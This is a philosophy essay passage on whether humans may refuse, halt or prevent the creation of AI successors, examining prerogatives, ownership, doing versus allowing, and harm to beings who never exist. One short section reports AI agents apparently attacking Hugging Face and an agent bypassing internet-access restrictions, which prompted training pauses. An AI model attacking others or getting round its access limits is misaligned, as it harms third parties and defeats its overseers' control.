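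Either kind of ban can be very demanding for her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* notes that if a person has a duty not to kill even to save her own life, she must accept her own death, which some philosophers think is sometimes too demanding. If stopping the neighbour's project counts as harming someone, the woman whose life depends on stopping it must also accept her death.

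It is not obvious who the victim would be, because if the project stops early enough, the successors never exist. The engineers lose their work, but if every setback counts as harm, the no-harm prerogative permits almost nothing. Suppose a woman outbids a successor company for a field. The company is worse off than if it had bought the field, and it would have done more good with the land than she will. Yet hardly anybody thinks she has wronged the company, and the simplest explanation is that the field did not belong to it.

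### Permissions based on ownership

Some philosophers base the whole permission on what belongs to whom. In *From Rights to Prerogatives*, Muñoz starts from how people justify refusing. Someone who refuses to donate a kidney can say, "It's mine," and someone who refuses to steal one for a patient can say, "It's theirs." Neither is claiming that one person's welfare matters more than another's. Muñoz infers that the permission not to sacrifice oneself and the ban on sacrificing others may both come from rights. Scheffler's theory has no such link, which is why it could permit harming the uncle.

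However, familiar kinds of rights, such as a right against interference, do not show that an act is permissible. Suppose everybody promises not to stop a sect from feeding its children a harmful herb. The parents now have a right against interference, but they still act wrongly if they feed their children the herb. Similarly, a rule against taking a woman's land by force does not show that she is right to keep it from AI successors, or that her neighbour is right to build them.

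An act can be wrong even if it violates nobody's rights. Muñoz thinks it would be wrong to dump sludge on the Moon, although nobody owns the Moon. He adds in a note that if it is wrong not to create happy people, it is wrong without wronging anyone. So even if beings who never exist have no rights, that is not enough to show that stopping a successor project is permissible.

Muñoz proposes that people have rights against themselves, which they can waive. A woman's body is off limits to everyone, herself included, unless she consents. If she decides to donate a kidney, her decision is her consent, so she cannot deliberately violate her own right, and the right does not make donating wrong. If she decides to keep the kidney, the right remains in force, and she can cite it to justify her refusal to others.

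He acknowledges that if donating would do more good, she may have to waive her right. To block this, he gives her a further right not to lose her right to the kidney, then another right not to lose that one, and so on without end, which he admits is extravagant. He concludes that philosophers can either accept rights against oneself, which are controversial, or give up on finding a common source for the permission and the ban.

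*Self-Ownership and Agent-Centered Options* (Lazar 2020) argues that people own their interests and so have a say in how they are used. A woman can count her own loss as a reason not to make way for successors, or she can set it aside and volunteer. *Moral Status and Agent-Centred Options* (Lazar 2019) argues that if people always had to make whatever sacrifice was best overall, they would be merely places where value occurs, when in fact they matter in themselves. This applies directly to Shiller's argument, which makes a human being look like an inefficient place to store well-being. But successors would also matter in themselves, so once they exist, nobody may treat them that way either.

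Ownership limits the permission to refuse in a way that strong feelings do not. Bennett (1989), in *Two Departures from Consequentialism*, reads Scheffler's prerogative as covering whatever a person naturally wants, even if it does her no good. On that reading, the permission grows with the strength of the desire, so for someone who desperately wants there to be no successors anywhere, it could extend to other people's laboratories. If the permission depends on ownership, the language teacher who dreads the end of humanity may keep her house and her savings, but her dread gives her no say over what isn't hers, such as her neighbour's workshop.

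It is less clear what makes anything hers. Tadros (2020), in *Ownership and the Moral Significance of the Self*, objects that self-ownership is a conclusion of moral argument and cannot be its source. This objection barely weakens a woman's claim to her own body, which most moral views would grant her in some form. It is much more serious for her claim to land and electricity, which she owns under laws that people made and could change. Someone who thinks successors should have her field because they would get a thousand times more good out of it will not be persuaded by her legal title to it.

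The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Fiona Woollard's partial answer, that people's bodies, time and resources would not truly belong to them if they had to give them up whenever someone else would benefit slightly more. That is a good reason for some permission to keep things. But successors would benefit far more than slightly, and the size of the benefit still matters on these views. Muñoz thinks that a person whose kidney could save 1,000 lives has to donate it. On the invented figures, the ten successors' lives are worth as much as 1,000 human lives. A woman can reply that her life is worth more than a kidney, but the fact that her life belongs to her does not settle the matter by itself.

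### The six acts again

The pure-cost prerogative, the no-harm prerogative and ownership give different answers about the six ways of saying no to successors.

| Act | Pure-cost prerogative | No-harm prerogative | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Refusing to die | Permitted if M is large enough | Permitted if M is large enough | Covers it |
| 2. Keeping resources | Permitted if M is large enough | Also requires that keeping them harms nobody | Covers what is really hers |
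| 3. Declining to build | Permitted if M is large enough | Permitted if M is large enough | Covers it |
| 4. Stopping one's own project | Permitted if M is large enough | Also requires that stopping harms nobody | Covers it if the project is hers alone and no successor is conscious yet |
| 5. Stopping other people's projects | Permitted if M is large enough | Also requires that stopping harms nobody | Does not cover it |
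| 6. Destroying existing successors | Permitted if M is large enough | Forbidden | Does not cover it |

Ownership helps most with declining to build. Suppose an engineer would mildly dislike working on a successor project, at a cost to her of 0.02 units, and that nobody else could do the job. If the project would create ten successors, she needs an M of 50,000 to turn it down. That is a bad result, since most people think that she may choose her own work. If the permission rests on ownership, she can simply say that her labour is hers. (If another engineer would take the job anyway, the successors lose almost nothing by her refusal, and even a small M will do.)

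A founder who cancels her own project is in a weaker position. She may have partners who own half of it, or staff whose contracts she would break. And if one of the successors is already conscious, she can no longer treat it as equipment and, on the view that conscious beings own themselves, she doesn't own it.

When the project is someone else's, ownership counts against stopping it. The neighbour can say "It's mine" about his workshop and his labour, just as the woman can about her house. She may still stop him from using her things, for example by refusing to sell him her field or objecting if he diverts her water. If his project would kill her, she may also be able to appeal to self-defence, but that appeal depends on the threat he poses to her, not on her permission to withhold help. Interference that her ownership doesn't justify may still be permissible, but it needs another justification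 strong enough to overcome the neighbour's claim to what is his.

People who own a great deal can avoid this limit. The power company that is a project's only possible supplier owns the electricity, so ownership covers its refusal to sell, even though the refusal ends the project. Someone who owned every advanced chip in the world could keep successors from ever existing without touching anyone else's property. A government could even nationalise the power stations and then claim that it was only keeping its own electricity. It would be strange if acquiring the means of building successors turned an unjustified act of prevention into a justified refusal. The more completely a person controls what others need, the less we can settle whether she may withhold it by pointing out that she owns it.

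The same problem arises with successors who already exist and run on servers a woman owns. She might not want to pay for their electricity forever. But a landlord may not cut off the power to a tenant's ventilator to save on the bill. He can ask for the money or help the tenant move. On the argument's assumptions about the successors, she owes them at least as much before she switches anything off.

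## When halting AI development is doing and when it is allowing

The no-harm prerogative forbids stopping a successor project only if stopping it harms somebody, so it matters whether a person who halts a project does something to the successors or only declines to help them. Philosophers have proposed several tests for telling doing from allowing. Each test starts with a harm, usually a death, and depends on how somebody's conduct led to it. To apply these tests to successors, we have to assume for now that beings who never come to exist have lost something, much as a person who dies has.

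### Three ropes

A man who cannot swim has fallen into a harbour. A woman on the quay could leave him to drown in three ways:

- She has a rope and does not throw it.
- She throws her rope but pulls it back before he can grab it.
- She has no rope herself. A fisherman next to her is about to throw his, and she holds his arm until it is too late.

A laboratory that never starts a successor project is like the woman who does not throw her rope. A laboratory that cancels its own half-finished training run is like the woman who pulls her rope back. A state that bans or sabotages other people's projects is like the woman who holds the fisherman's arm. The man drowns in all three cases, so any moral difference between them must come from how the woman contributed to his death.

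A person can do harm by keeping still, or merely allow it while taking an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives an example of each. An actor who stays at home on the night of a performance spoils the play, although he only failed to turn up. A donor who calls her lawyer to cancel a regular payment allows a starving child to die, although calling a lawyer is an action.

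### Foot, Quinn and Woollard

Philippa Foot's 1967 article began the modern debate. As Fiona Woollard explains in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, Foot thought that a person does harm by starting the sequence of events that leads to it, or by keeping that sequence going when it would otherwise have stopped. A person allows harm by failing to stop the sequence, or by removing an obstacle that would have stopped it. The woman on the quay did not push the man in, so on the usual reading of Foot she only allows him to drown, even if she holds the fisherman's arm.

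That reading would suit a state that wants to ban successors, but it has implausible consequences in other cases. Jeff McMahan describes someone who jumps from a burning building towards a net that a firefighter has put out. The jumper's enemy whisks the net away. The usual reading implies that the enemy merely allows the jumper to die, since he has only removed an obstacle to the jumper's death, but most people would say that he killed the jumper.

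Successors also differ from the man in the harbour because the water threatens him, whereas nothing threatens them. They don't exist unless somebody builds them. One of Warren Quinn's examples suggests that this difference matters less than it seems to. A helpful man lights his elderly neighbour's furnace whenever it is about to run out of fuel. One day he rushes off to save some friends, and the neighbour freezes. No danger was under way when he left, but he still only allowed his neighbour to die. Woollard concludes that it doesn't matter when the threat begins, only whether the sequence of events is independent of the person's conduct in the right way. She adds that Foot never explained what the right way is.

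Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, looks instead at a person's most direct contribution to the harm. She does the harm if that contribution is an action (positive agency) and allows it if it is a failure to act (negative agency). Suppose the woman with the rope is chatting on the phone while the man drowns. Chatting is an action, but it contributes to his death only by explaining why she doesn't throw the rope, so she allows him to die. If she pulls her rope back or holds the fisherman's arm, her most direct contribution is an action, so she does harm.

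Quinn makes an exception when someone lets an object keep running because it serves their purpose. Suppose a passenger sees someone tied to the track and could stop the train, but lets it run on because it is taking him to people he wants to rescue. Quinn thinks the passenger kills the person on the track, although he never moves. By the same reasoning, if an official sees an automatic cut-off shutting down a rival's data centre and doesn't intervene because she wants the data centre shut, she does more than allow the shutdown.

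Woollard keeps Foot's idea of sequences but adds that ownership matters. The absence of something, such as a net that nobody put out, is normally just a background condition for a death, but it becomes part of what brings about the death if the missing thing belonged to the victim. She imagines a man who needs a net to save his wife from a fire, and who takes one from under a stranger. He does harm if the net belongs to the stranger, but if it is his own, he merely refuses to let the stranger use it. His motive is equally good in both cases, so it can't explain the difference.

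A woman who pulls back her own rope therefore only allows the man to drown. The fisherman's rope is a harder case, because it belongs to neither the woman nor the drowning man. But Woollard's reason for caring about ownership seems to cover it. The rescue required only that the woman stand aside, so holding the fisherman's arm looks like doing rather than allowing. The same goes for a state that stops a private laboratory. Successors who don't exist yet own nothing, but the builder owns the chips and the workshop and needs no help from the state.

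### Withdrawing one's own aid

In a 1993 article, McMahan worked out the most detailed test of whether withdrawing protection counts as doing or allowing. It counts as allowing only if the person who withdraws the protection also provided it, and the protection either still needs something from that person or is not yet working.

The harbour case illustrates each possibility. If the woman pulls her rope back before it reaches the man, it is not yet working, so she allows him to drown. If he has hold of the rope but it supports him only while she grips the other end, she also allows him to drown if she lets go. But if she has tied the rope to a bollard and he is hanging on safely, she kills him by untying it, even though the rope is hers.

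A laboratory that cancels a half-finished training run is like the woman whose rope is still in the air. The run hasn't produced any successors yet, and it needs a constant supply of electricity and engineers' work. McMahan gives a closer example. A man learns that his accountant, through a misunderstanding, is about to give away a tenth of the man's income to save people in a remote village, and he calls to stop him. Most people would say that the man lets the villagers die, whether or not they think he acts wrongly.

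On McMahan's test, deleting finished successors who maintain their own equipment counts as doing, because they no longer need anything from the laboratory. The case is harder when the successors are already conscious but the laboratory still has to pay for their power. Cutting them off counts as allowing on this test, because they still need something from the laboratory to continue existing. But parents who stop feeding their baby also withdraw something the baby still needs, so calling conduct "allowing" does not excuse it.

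The agent's reasons matter too. Woollard imagines that the man takes back his net only because the heat might damage its expensive frame. She reports that many people would call this murder, but would not say the same if he had refused to put the net there at all. She suggests that he merely allows the death, but that he does so by acting, which seems to require a better excuse than not acting. So a laboratory that cancels a run to save a little electricity may need a better excuse than one that never started the run, even if both only allow the successors not to exist.

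McMahan lets one person act on behalf of another, so a second firefighter may move a net that the first one put out. A state could likewise withdraw its own money from a successor project. But a ban on private laboratories does not count as withdrawing aid just because they depend on the state's roads, courts and power grid. If it did, imprisoning a baker would also count as withdrawing aid, since bakers depend on the same services.

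### Blocking someone else's rescue

Matthew Hanser argued in 1999 that preventing people from being saved is a third category, distinct from killing and letting die. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks preventing a rescue is no worse than letting someone die, other things being equal. They are not equal if the resources the victim needs belong to someone other than the person preventing the rescue. So the woman who pulls back her own rope acts no worse than the woman who never threw it, but the woman who holds the fisherman's arm acts worse than either. Timothy Hall also gives these cases their own category, "denials of resources", and thinks their moral status depends largely on who has a right to the resource.

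Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland call removing a barrier to harm "enabling" harm, and they place it between doing harm and allowing it. They think people should give up more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid merely allowing it, and more still to avoid doing it.

Their idea would change Scheffler's rule by making M, the extra weight a person may give her own interests, depend on whether she allows, enables or does the harm. Suppose, purely for illustration, that M is 1,000 for allowing a loss, 100 for enabling it and 10 for doing it, and that a woman's life is worth 1 unit and each successor's is worth 100. She may refuse to die for ten successors, because refusing only allows the loss. She may not stop a neighbour from building ten successors that would use up what keeps her alive, because stopping him enables the loss and M is then too low. She could stop him if he were building only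 one, but she could not kill that successor once it existed, even to save herself. On this view, people may refuse more often than they may prevent, and prevent more often than they may kill, but none of these is absolutely banned.

| Test | Not throwing one's rope (never starting) | Pulling back one's rope (stopping one's own run) | Holding back another's rope (a ban or sabotage) |
|---|---|---|---|
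| Foot, on the usual reading | Allowing | Allowing | Allowing |
| Quinn | Allowing | Doing | Doing |
| Woollard | Allowing | Allowing | Doing, if her reasoning extends to a rescuer's property |
| McMahan | Allowing | Allowing, if the run is unfinished | Doing |
| Hanser | Allowing | Preventing a rescue, no worse than allowing | Preventing a rescue, worse than allowing |
| Barry and Øverland | Allowing | Enabling | Enabling |

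The tests agree only about the laboratory that never starts. Defending a ban as a mere refusal to help requires the usual reading of Foot, which also implies that the man who took away the net merely allowed harm.

People's intuitions may not settle the disputed cases. Fiery Cushman and colleagues found in experiments that moral judgments influence whether people describe conduct as doing or allowing. Someone who dreads successors may therefore see a ban as merely allowing them not to exist, while someone who longs for them sees it as actively preventing them, even if the two people agree on every fact about the ban.

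### The halts of 2026

Some real halts resemble the rope cases because the company stopped its own work and could resume it later. After finding in July 2026 that its AI agents had probably attacked the company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, after an agent bypassed restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

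The July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" concerns other developers' work because it was about the pace of the whole field. A letter stops nobody by itself, but a government that enforced such a slowdown would be actively preventing others from developing AI, which is doing rather than allowing.

OpenAI and the letter both argued on safety grounds. Neither relied on a permission to put oneself ahead of beings with better lives, so the two cases illustrate the kinds of conduct but don't test that permission.

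### Shiller's case against the distinction

If doing harm is much worse than failing to prevent it, someone could accept the Future Nonmaleficence Principle and still reject the Future Beneficence Principle, which the case for replacement depends on. Shiller tries to rule out this position.

Shiller suspects that doing harm seems worse than allowing it mainly because people who do harm usually intend it. A well-known pair of cases from James Rachels supports him. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones goes upstairs to drown his cousin, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and watches him die. Both want the death, and most people find it hard to see how Jones is any better. Shiller adds that neither of his principles mentions intentions, so a difference in intention cannot explain why someone would accept one but not the other.

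But the distinction between doing and allowing seems to matter even when nobody intends a death. Frances Kamm imagines a driver who is taking five people to hospital for an antidote to snake venom. One person is blocking the only road, and the five will die if she doesn't drive over him. She would be delighted if he jumped clear, but most people still think she must stop.

Quinn also replies to Rachels. He claims only that doing harm takes more to *justify* than allowing it, so someone who allows harm without justification can be as much to blame as someone who does it without justification. He compares the right to keep the police out of one's house with the right to keep out the neighbours. It takes less to justify a police search, but an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse. Similarly, a laboratory with no good reason for refusing to build might be as much to blame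 as a state with no good reason for its ban, although the laboratory's refusal would have been easier to justify.

Shiller next considers the idea that people are allowed to fail to raise well-being but not to lower it. He replies that this distinction hardly applies to the far future because of the non-identity problem, since people can only choose between one population and another. A rule against lowering well-being would then have to forbid choosing the population with less of it, so anyone who follows the rule will choose the population with more, as beneficence requires. In the running example, choosing the future with 1 unit over the one with 1,000 both fails to raise well-being and lowers it.

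### Finding a baseline

In a footnote, Shiller considers a subtler way to separate his principles. Perhaps history is already on a course, and people have a duty not to change it for the worse but no duty to change it for the better. He connects this idea with what the philosopher Carolina Sartorio calls moral inertia. Shiller grants that it may work when people can tell where history is going apart from their own choices, but he doubts that they can when the future depends as heavily on those choices as it does with artificial replacement.

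Shiller is right about humanity as a whole. If everyone is deciding together whether to build successors, there is no fact about what will happen apart from that decision. The situation is different for one person or country when others are already building. Suppose a laboratory is a month away from finishing ten successors, and a minister in another country is wondering whether to sabotage it. She knows that if she does nothing, the successors will exist and their lives will be worth 1,000 units. This meets his condition, because the course of events is clear apart from her choice.

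So the distinction between doing and allowing still applies in this case, but it counts against the minister. If she sabotages the laboratory, she prevents a better future that was otherwise going to happen, whereas an engineer who turns down a job that nobody else could do leaves the course of events unchanged. Answering Shiller by appealing to a baseline therefore provides a defence of refusing to build AI successors, but makes it harder to defend stopping others from building them.

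How people describe an outcome can make it hard to agree on the baseline. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two plans for a disease expected to kill 600 people. When one plan would "save 200" for certain, 72% preferred it to a one in three chance of saving everyone. When the same plan was described as one in which "400 people will die", only 22% preferred it. The first description made survival look like a gain, while the second made death look like a loss. Opponents of a ban on successors can similarly talk of ten lives lost, while its supporters can talk of leaving the world as it is.

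Kamm answers that the correct baseline is what would happen if the agent did not intervene, however the case is described. She also points out that all six people in her snake-venom case stand to lose their lives, so describing one death as a loss and the other five as missed gains cannot explain why it is wrong to run the one person over. Colombo objects that Kamm can be sure of her baseline only because she already accepts a particular account of doing and allowing.

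Kamm makes an exception for cases where a second cause is waiting in reserve, which are common in politics. Frances Howard-Snyder imagines an assassin, Sassan, who shoots Victor while a colleague stands ready to shoot Victor if Sassan hesitates. Victor would have died anyway, but Sassan obviously killed him. Likewise, a state that blows up a data centre cannot excuse itself by saying that an ally had a missile aimed at the same building. Given the ally's missile, the successors may have lost little by the first state's act, but it was still an act and not an omission.

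It can be unclear whether a state is intervening. Suppose the law forbids anyone to build successors without a licence, and a minister blocks a project by not answering its application. Her most direct contribution looks like an inaction. If the law instead allowed every project she did not object to, she would have to act to block it. It would be strange if a parliament could make prevention innocent by changing the procedure in this way. A better description includes the police, who will intervene if the builder goes ahead without permission. Under either law, the state prevents the project by threatening the builder, so it is doing something rather than merely allowing the project to fail.

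Earlier decisions can also make the distinction hard to apply. Suppose a government fits chips with a device that will shut down any successor project. Years later, a project is about to set it off, and the government could still disable the device. Leaving it alone resembles a case discussed by Jason Hanna, in which someone poisoned a teapot this morning and can still warn the person who will drink the tea this afternoon. Hanna thinks the poisoner has to give the warning even if she could save five strangers from drowning instead, which suggests that keeping quiet is worse than ordinary letting die. But if an unconscious person blocks the only road to the teapot, she may not drive over him, even to save five people from her own poison. So keeping quiet also seems less bad than killing. Leaving the device running probably falls between doing and allowing too.

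If every country and company freely joined a worldwide treaty to halt AI development, nobody outside it would be building, and the treaty would look like humanity's refusal to build. If one company wanted to continue, the others could describe the treaty as a joint refusal, but that company could reply that they were preventing it from building.

### The paralysis argument

In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) raise a more general problem for anyone who applies the distinction to the far future. They argue that if doing harm is much worse than allowing it, people should do almost nothing.

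Even a drive to the supermarket slightly delays other people, and a delay of milliseconds can change which child a couple conceives. The children who exist because of the drive will grow up and drive too. An average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three accidents in a thousand are fatal. So the drive may eventually cause many deaths, though it is just as likely to prevent many by changing who is on the road.

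MacAskill and Mogensen use the example of a pair of magic dice to argue that the rescues do not cancel out the deaths. Anyone who rolls the dice gets a dollar, but a low roll saves someone's life and a high roll kills someone. Most people who believe in constraints would say that nobody should roll the dice, since the chance of saving one person does not make up for the chance of killing another. They explain this by the principle that reasons against harming people are stronger than reasons for benefiting them by the same amount.

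Suppose that a death a person causes counts ten times as much as a life she saves. If each unforeseen effect of her drive is equally likely to kill or to save one person, its average value is (1 − 10) ÷ 2, or −4.5. A thousand such effects total −4,500, which outweighs any benefit from the milk. If she stays at home, people will still die and still survive, but she will have merely allowed it. Deaths she allows count only once, so they balance the lives she allows others to save, and the total is zero.

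The calculation assumes that causing a benefit does not also count for more than allowing one. MacAskill and Mogensen support this with the example of a woman who has a single dose of medicine. She can use it to save one person, or let somebody else use it to save five. She should obviously let the five be saved, and insisting on doing the saving herself would be vain.

The argument counts against building successors as well as against banning them. An engineer who builds them will cause countless unforeseen deaths, and so will an official who bans them. If both should do as little as possible, nobody builds or bans successors, and they never exist, since not building them takes no effort.

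MacAskill and Mogensen treat the conclusion that people should sit still as absurd, and as a reason to revise ordinary morality. Their preferred solution is for people to aim their actions at improving the very long-term future, so that the hope of long-run benefits can justify the risk of long-run harms. But this justifies only actions with that aim, so a person would have to devote her whole life to posterity, which they accept is extraordinarily demanding.

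This matters for anyone who hopes to defend prevention by rejecting the distinction between doing and allowing. If the paralysis argument persuades them to reject it, and they accept the paper's solution, they also lose most of the permission to favour themselves. They could no longer say that they may stop the builders because they may refuse to help, since they might not be permitted to refuse.

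One reply is that people are not responsible for harms that reach a victim through other people's free choices. The reckless driver, not the shopper, kills the pedestrian. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that an arms trader should refuse to sell weapons to a brutal dictator, even though the dictator will choose how to use them and could buy them elsewhere. The example is convincing about weapons, but the trader knows what the dictator will do, whereas the shopper has no idea whose death she might cause.

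Unruh (2023) gives a more promising reply in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*. She argues that the especially strong reason against doing harm applies only when conduct raises someone's risk of harm, judged in advance. A drive to the shops raises nobody's risk because, as far as anyone can tell, it is as likely to save any given person as to kill them.

MacAskill and Mogensen offer a counterexample to such replies. A town considers buying an ambulance whose computer won't brake for a pedestrian if braking would kill more people on board. Everyone in the town is equally likely to be a patient or a pedestrian, so the ambulance improves everyone's chances of survival. MacAskill and Mogensen still think it would be wrong for the town to use it. But people could object to the ambulance because they know exactly how it will kill, whereas nobody knows exactly how a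 trip to the shops might kill someone. The example therefore shows that lower risks for everyone don't always justify a harm, but it does less to defend the paralysis argument against these replies.

Unruh's reply explains how ordinary life can escape paralysis, but it doesn't excuse preventing successors from existing. If a project has a 90% chance of producing ten successors, a state that wrecks it raises the chance that they never exist from 10% to 100%. The state can foresee this and wants it to happen. If missing out on existence is a harm, and if possible successors can be at risk of it, the strong reason against doing harm applies in full to the state.

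### Acts without victims

The tests for doing and allowing classify conduct once a loss has been established, but they cannot show that there is a loss. Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, therefore defends the distinction together with a separate account of harm, on which a person is in a harmed condition if she is badly off or has lost well-being. If someone ends up in such a condition, the distinction helps explain how strong the reasons against the agent's conduct are.

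Quinn's reason for caring about the distinction also assumes a victim. He argues that if others could kill a man whenever they stood to gain more than he would lose, his body would not really be his. This explains why a saboteur may not kill an engineer, or delete a successor who is already conscious. It is much less clear how the argument could protect a successor who never exists, since there is no body or mind for anyone to take over.

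Suppose a woman on a quay mistakes a buoy for a drowning man. She pulls back the rope she has thrown and holds a fisherman's arm to stop him throwing his. On Quinn's test, her conduct is as active as it would be if a man were in the water. The fisherman may have a complaint about his arm, but nobody drowns. Similarly, a state that halts a successor project has certainly acted, but whether it has harmed anyone besides the builders depends on whether the successor is someone who can be harmed.

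## Whether beings who never exist lose anything

### A subtraction with a number missing

Suppose a government stops the neighbour's project a week before it would have produced ten successors. The comparative harm an act does to a person is the well-being she would have had without the act minus the well-being she has with it. If a thief takes a woman's bicycle, and her well-being for the year is 0.015 units instead of 0.02, he has harmed her by 0.005 units.

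Without the government's order, each of the ten successors has a well-being level of 100. If the order arrives in time, the successors never exist, so there is no second level to subtract from the first. Some philosophers assign zero well-being to those who never exist. Melinda Roberts argues that a person who never exists has no properties at all, and therefore has zero well-being. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *The Value of Existence*, reply that this looks contradictory, since having zero well-being would itself be a property. A life with zero well-being is one whose good and bad parts exactly balance, which requires someone to live it.

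An act can harm someone who doesn't exist yet. *In Defense of the Time-Relative Interest Account* distinguishes future individuals who will exist whether or not an act is done from those whose existence depends on it. Suppose a successor is due to start running next year, and a saboteur hides a fault in her server that will cut her well-being from 100 units to 50. If she will exist with or without the fault, he harms her by 50 units. But if he wrecks the server so that she never exists, he does not harm her under the comparative definition, because nobody is left with less well-being. This may seem odd, given that taking only half the value of her life does harm her.

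Never existing does not count as a harm under a broader definition either. Harman (2004) argues in *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?* that an action harms a person if it causes her pain, early death, bodily damage or deformity, even if she would not have existed without it. On this view, a polluter can harm people who owe their existence to the pollution. But a successor who never exists cannot suffer any of these harms.

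### Better for someone, or only good for her

Many philosophers think we cannot compare existing with never existing from the point of view of the person concerned. Jan Narveson argued that a birth increases nobody's happiness, since the child did not exist in a less happy state beforehand. John Broome gives a more formal argument. If it were better for a woman to live than never to have lived, then never living would have been worse for her. But there would have been no "her" for it to be worse for, so living cannot be better for her.

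This means the government doesn't harm the successors, but similar reasoning implies that people who create miserable beings don't harm them either. Philosophy Now's *The Goodness of Existence* describes Joel Feinberg's argument that coming into existence can never be a harm, because non-existence is not a state in which anybody can be better off. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *It's Good To Create Happy People*, objects that if an act is bad only when it leaves someone worse off, there is nothing bad about a machine that produces babies over a furnace. So anyone who argues that existence can't be compared with non-existence needs another explanation of why it is wrong to build a successor who will spend her life in agony.

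Arrhenius and Rabinowicz question Broome's assumption that if existing is better for a person than never existing, then never existing would have been worse for her had she never lived. They argue that "better for" relates two states of affairs and a person, and can hold only if all three exist. States of affairs are abstract, so both exist even though only one is actual, but a person exists only if she lives. Once a successor exists, it can therefore be true that existing is better for her than never existing. If nobody had built her, she would not have existed, so the relation could not hold and nothing would have been worse for her. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz suggest that people find the assumption natural because they usually compare outcomes in which the person exists either way.

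One way to compare a person's existing with her never existing, without assigning her a level of well-being if she never exists, is to imagine a guardian angel who cares only about her. The angel would prefer a good life for her to no life, and no life to a miserable one. Proponents of this test admit that it may be circular, since preferring something for her sake might just mean preferring what is better for her.

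On this view, whether anybody can complain about the government's order depends on whether it works. If the order arrives too late, ten successors will exist who can truly say that the delay was better for them, but an order that works is worse for nobody, because the successors never exist.

McMahan (2013), in *Causing People to Exist and Saving People's Lives*, agrees with Broome that existing can't be better for a person than never existing, but holds that causing a person to exist can still be good for her. A benefit is comparative if going without it would be worse for the person, and non-comparative if it would not. A doctor who cures a woman's asthma gives her a comparative benefit, because she would otherwise have kept wheezing. A builder who creates a successor gives the successor a non-comparative benefit worth 100 units. If the government stops him, he doesn't give that benefit,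 but nobody goes without it. The same reasoning applies to the furnace case, because a life of agony is bad for the person who lives it even if it is not worse for her than never existing.

So Broome, McMahan, and Arrhenius and Rabinowicz disagree about what successors would gain by existing, but on all their views the government leaves no successor worse off if it acts before any exist.

### Happy lives and miserable lives

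There might still be a reason to create successors even if their absence harms nobody. Most people doubt this in the human case because they accept the *procreation asymmetry*, which says that there is a strong moral reason not to create someone whose life would be miserable, but no moral reason to create someone just because her life would be good. Narveson's slogan for this attitude, quoted in *The Time Relative Account of Interests*, is that we are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." For example, a couple should not conceive if they know that any child of theirs would live for two years in constant pain, but if their child would be happy, they don't need to justify deciding not to have one.

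The asymmetry would greatly help the government's case. If the prospect of ten wonderful lives gives nobody a reason to create them, the government has to justify its decision only to the builder and anyone else who already exists.

It is hard to explain why a person's future misery should count against creating her if her future happiness would not count in favor. McMahan, in *Compensation for Wrongful Life*, considers the explanation that creating a miserable person harms her non-comparatively, that is, without making her worse off than she would otherwise have been. If so, creating a happy person should benefit her in the same way, and anyone who denies that this benefit is a reason to create her has to explain why.

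One way to answer is to separate whether the good parts of a life cancel out its bad parts from whether they give people a reason to create it. Every life contains some suffering, so if the good parts did not cancel out the bad, it would be wrong to have even the luckiest child unless other people benefited enough. David Benatar accepts roughly this conclusion. McMahan replies with a case in which only one of two couples can have birth control. One couple's child would live for about two years in almost unbroken pain. The other couple's child would live happily for more than eighty years, but the ordinary pains of that long life would add up to slightly more pain in total. Benatar's view implies that the second couple should get the birth control, which is very hard to believe. The good parts of a life must therefore cancel out the bad, but a defender of the asymmetry can say that they still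 give no reason to create it.

McMahan's main argument against that position compares two unrelated choices. His example is about people who would live to 80 or to 60, but it works equally well with successors. In one factory, a machine will produce a successor with a life worth 60 unless an engineer flips a switch, in which case it will produce a different successor with a life worth 100. Most people think flipping the switch would be better. In another factory, a machine will produce a successor with a life worth 100 if an engineer presses a button, and nobody otherwise. According to the asymmetry, not pressing the button is no worse than pressing it.

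Flipping the switch and pressing the button have equally good results, since each adds one life worth 100. Leaving the switch alone, which adds a life worth 60, is worse than adding a life worth 100, but leaving the button alone, which adds nobody, is not. It seems to follow that adding a life worth 60 is worse than adding nobody, which is absurd, since a life worth 60 is excellent.

A defender can reply that these outcomes are only roughly comparable. If "no worse" does not mean "at least as good", we cannot chain the comparisons together. McMahan accepts that this might block the proof, but he still thinks it is arbitrary to count extra happiness when the alternative is a less happy person and not when the alternative is nobody.

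Bentham's Bulldog raises a related problem about ranking. Suppose one button creates Bob with a life worth 100, a second makes Joe, who already exists, half a unit better off, and a third creates Bob with a life worth only 10 and makes Joe one unit better off. If creating Bob is neutral, the second button is better than the first, and the third is better than the second because Joe gains more. But the third is obviously worse than the first.

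The usual reply is that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse, and not exactly as good either. A choice between careers in teaching and carpentry can be similar, since neither has to be better and an extra pound a week for carpentry would not settle it. But Bentham's Bulldog points out that adding a happy person could then stop another change from being an improvement. If Joe gains one unit of wellbeing and a happy successor is also created, the world might not be better than before, although Joe has gained and nobody has lost. Besides, an enormous pay rise would settle the career choice, whereas on this view creating a successor with a life worth a trillion units would still not be better than creating nobody.

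These arguments make it hard to believe that good lives add nothing of value to the world, but they do not show that couples have a duty to have children. Harman accepts that there is a reason to create every happy child one could create, but she thinks that reasons to benefit people are weaker than reasons not to harm them. In her view, a couple who remain childless do nothing bad and only fail to do something good. McMahan (2024), in *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, similarly defends a weaker asymmetry, on which there is some reason to create a person with a good life, but a stronger reason not to create a person whose life would be as bad as the other's would be good.

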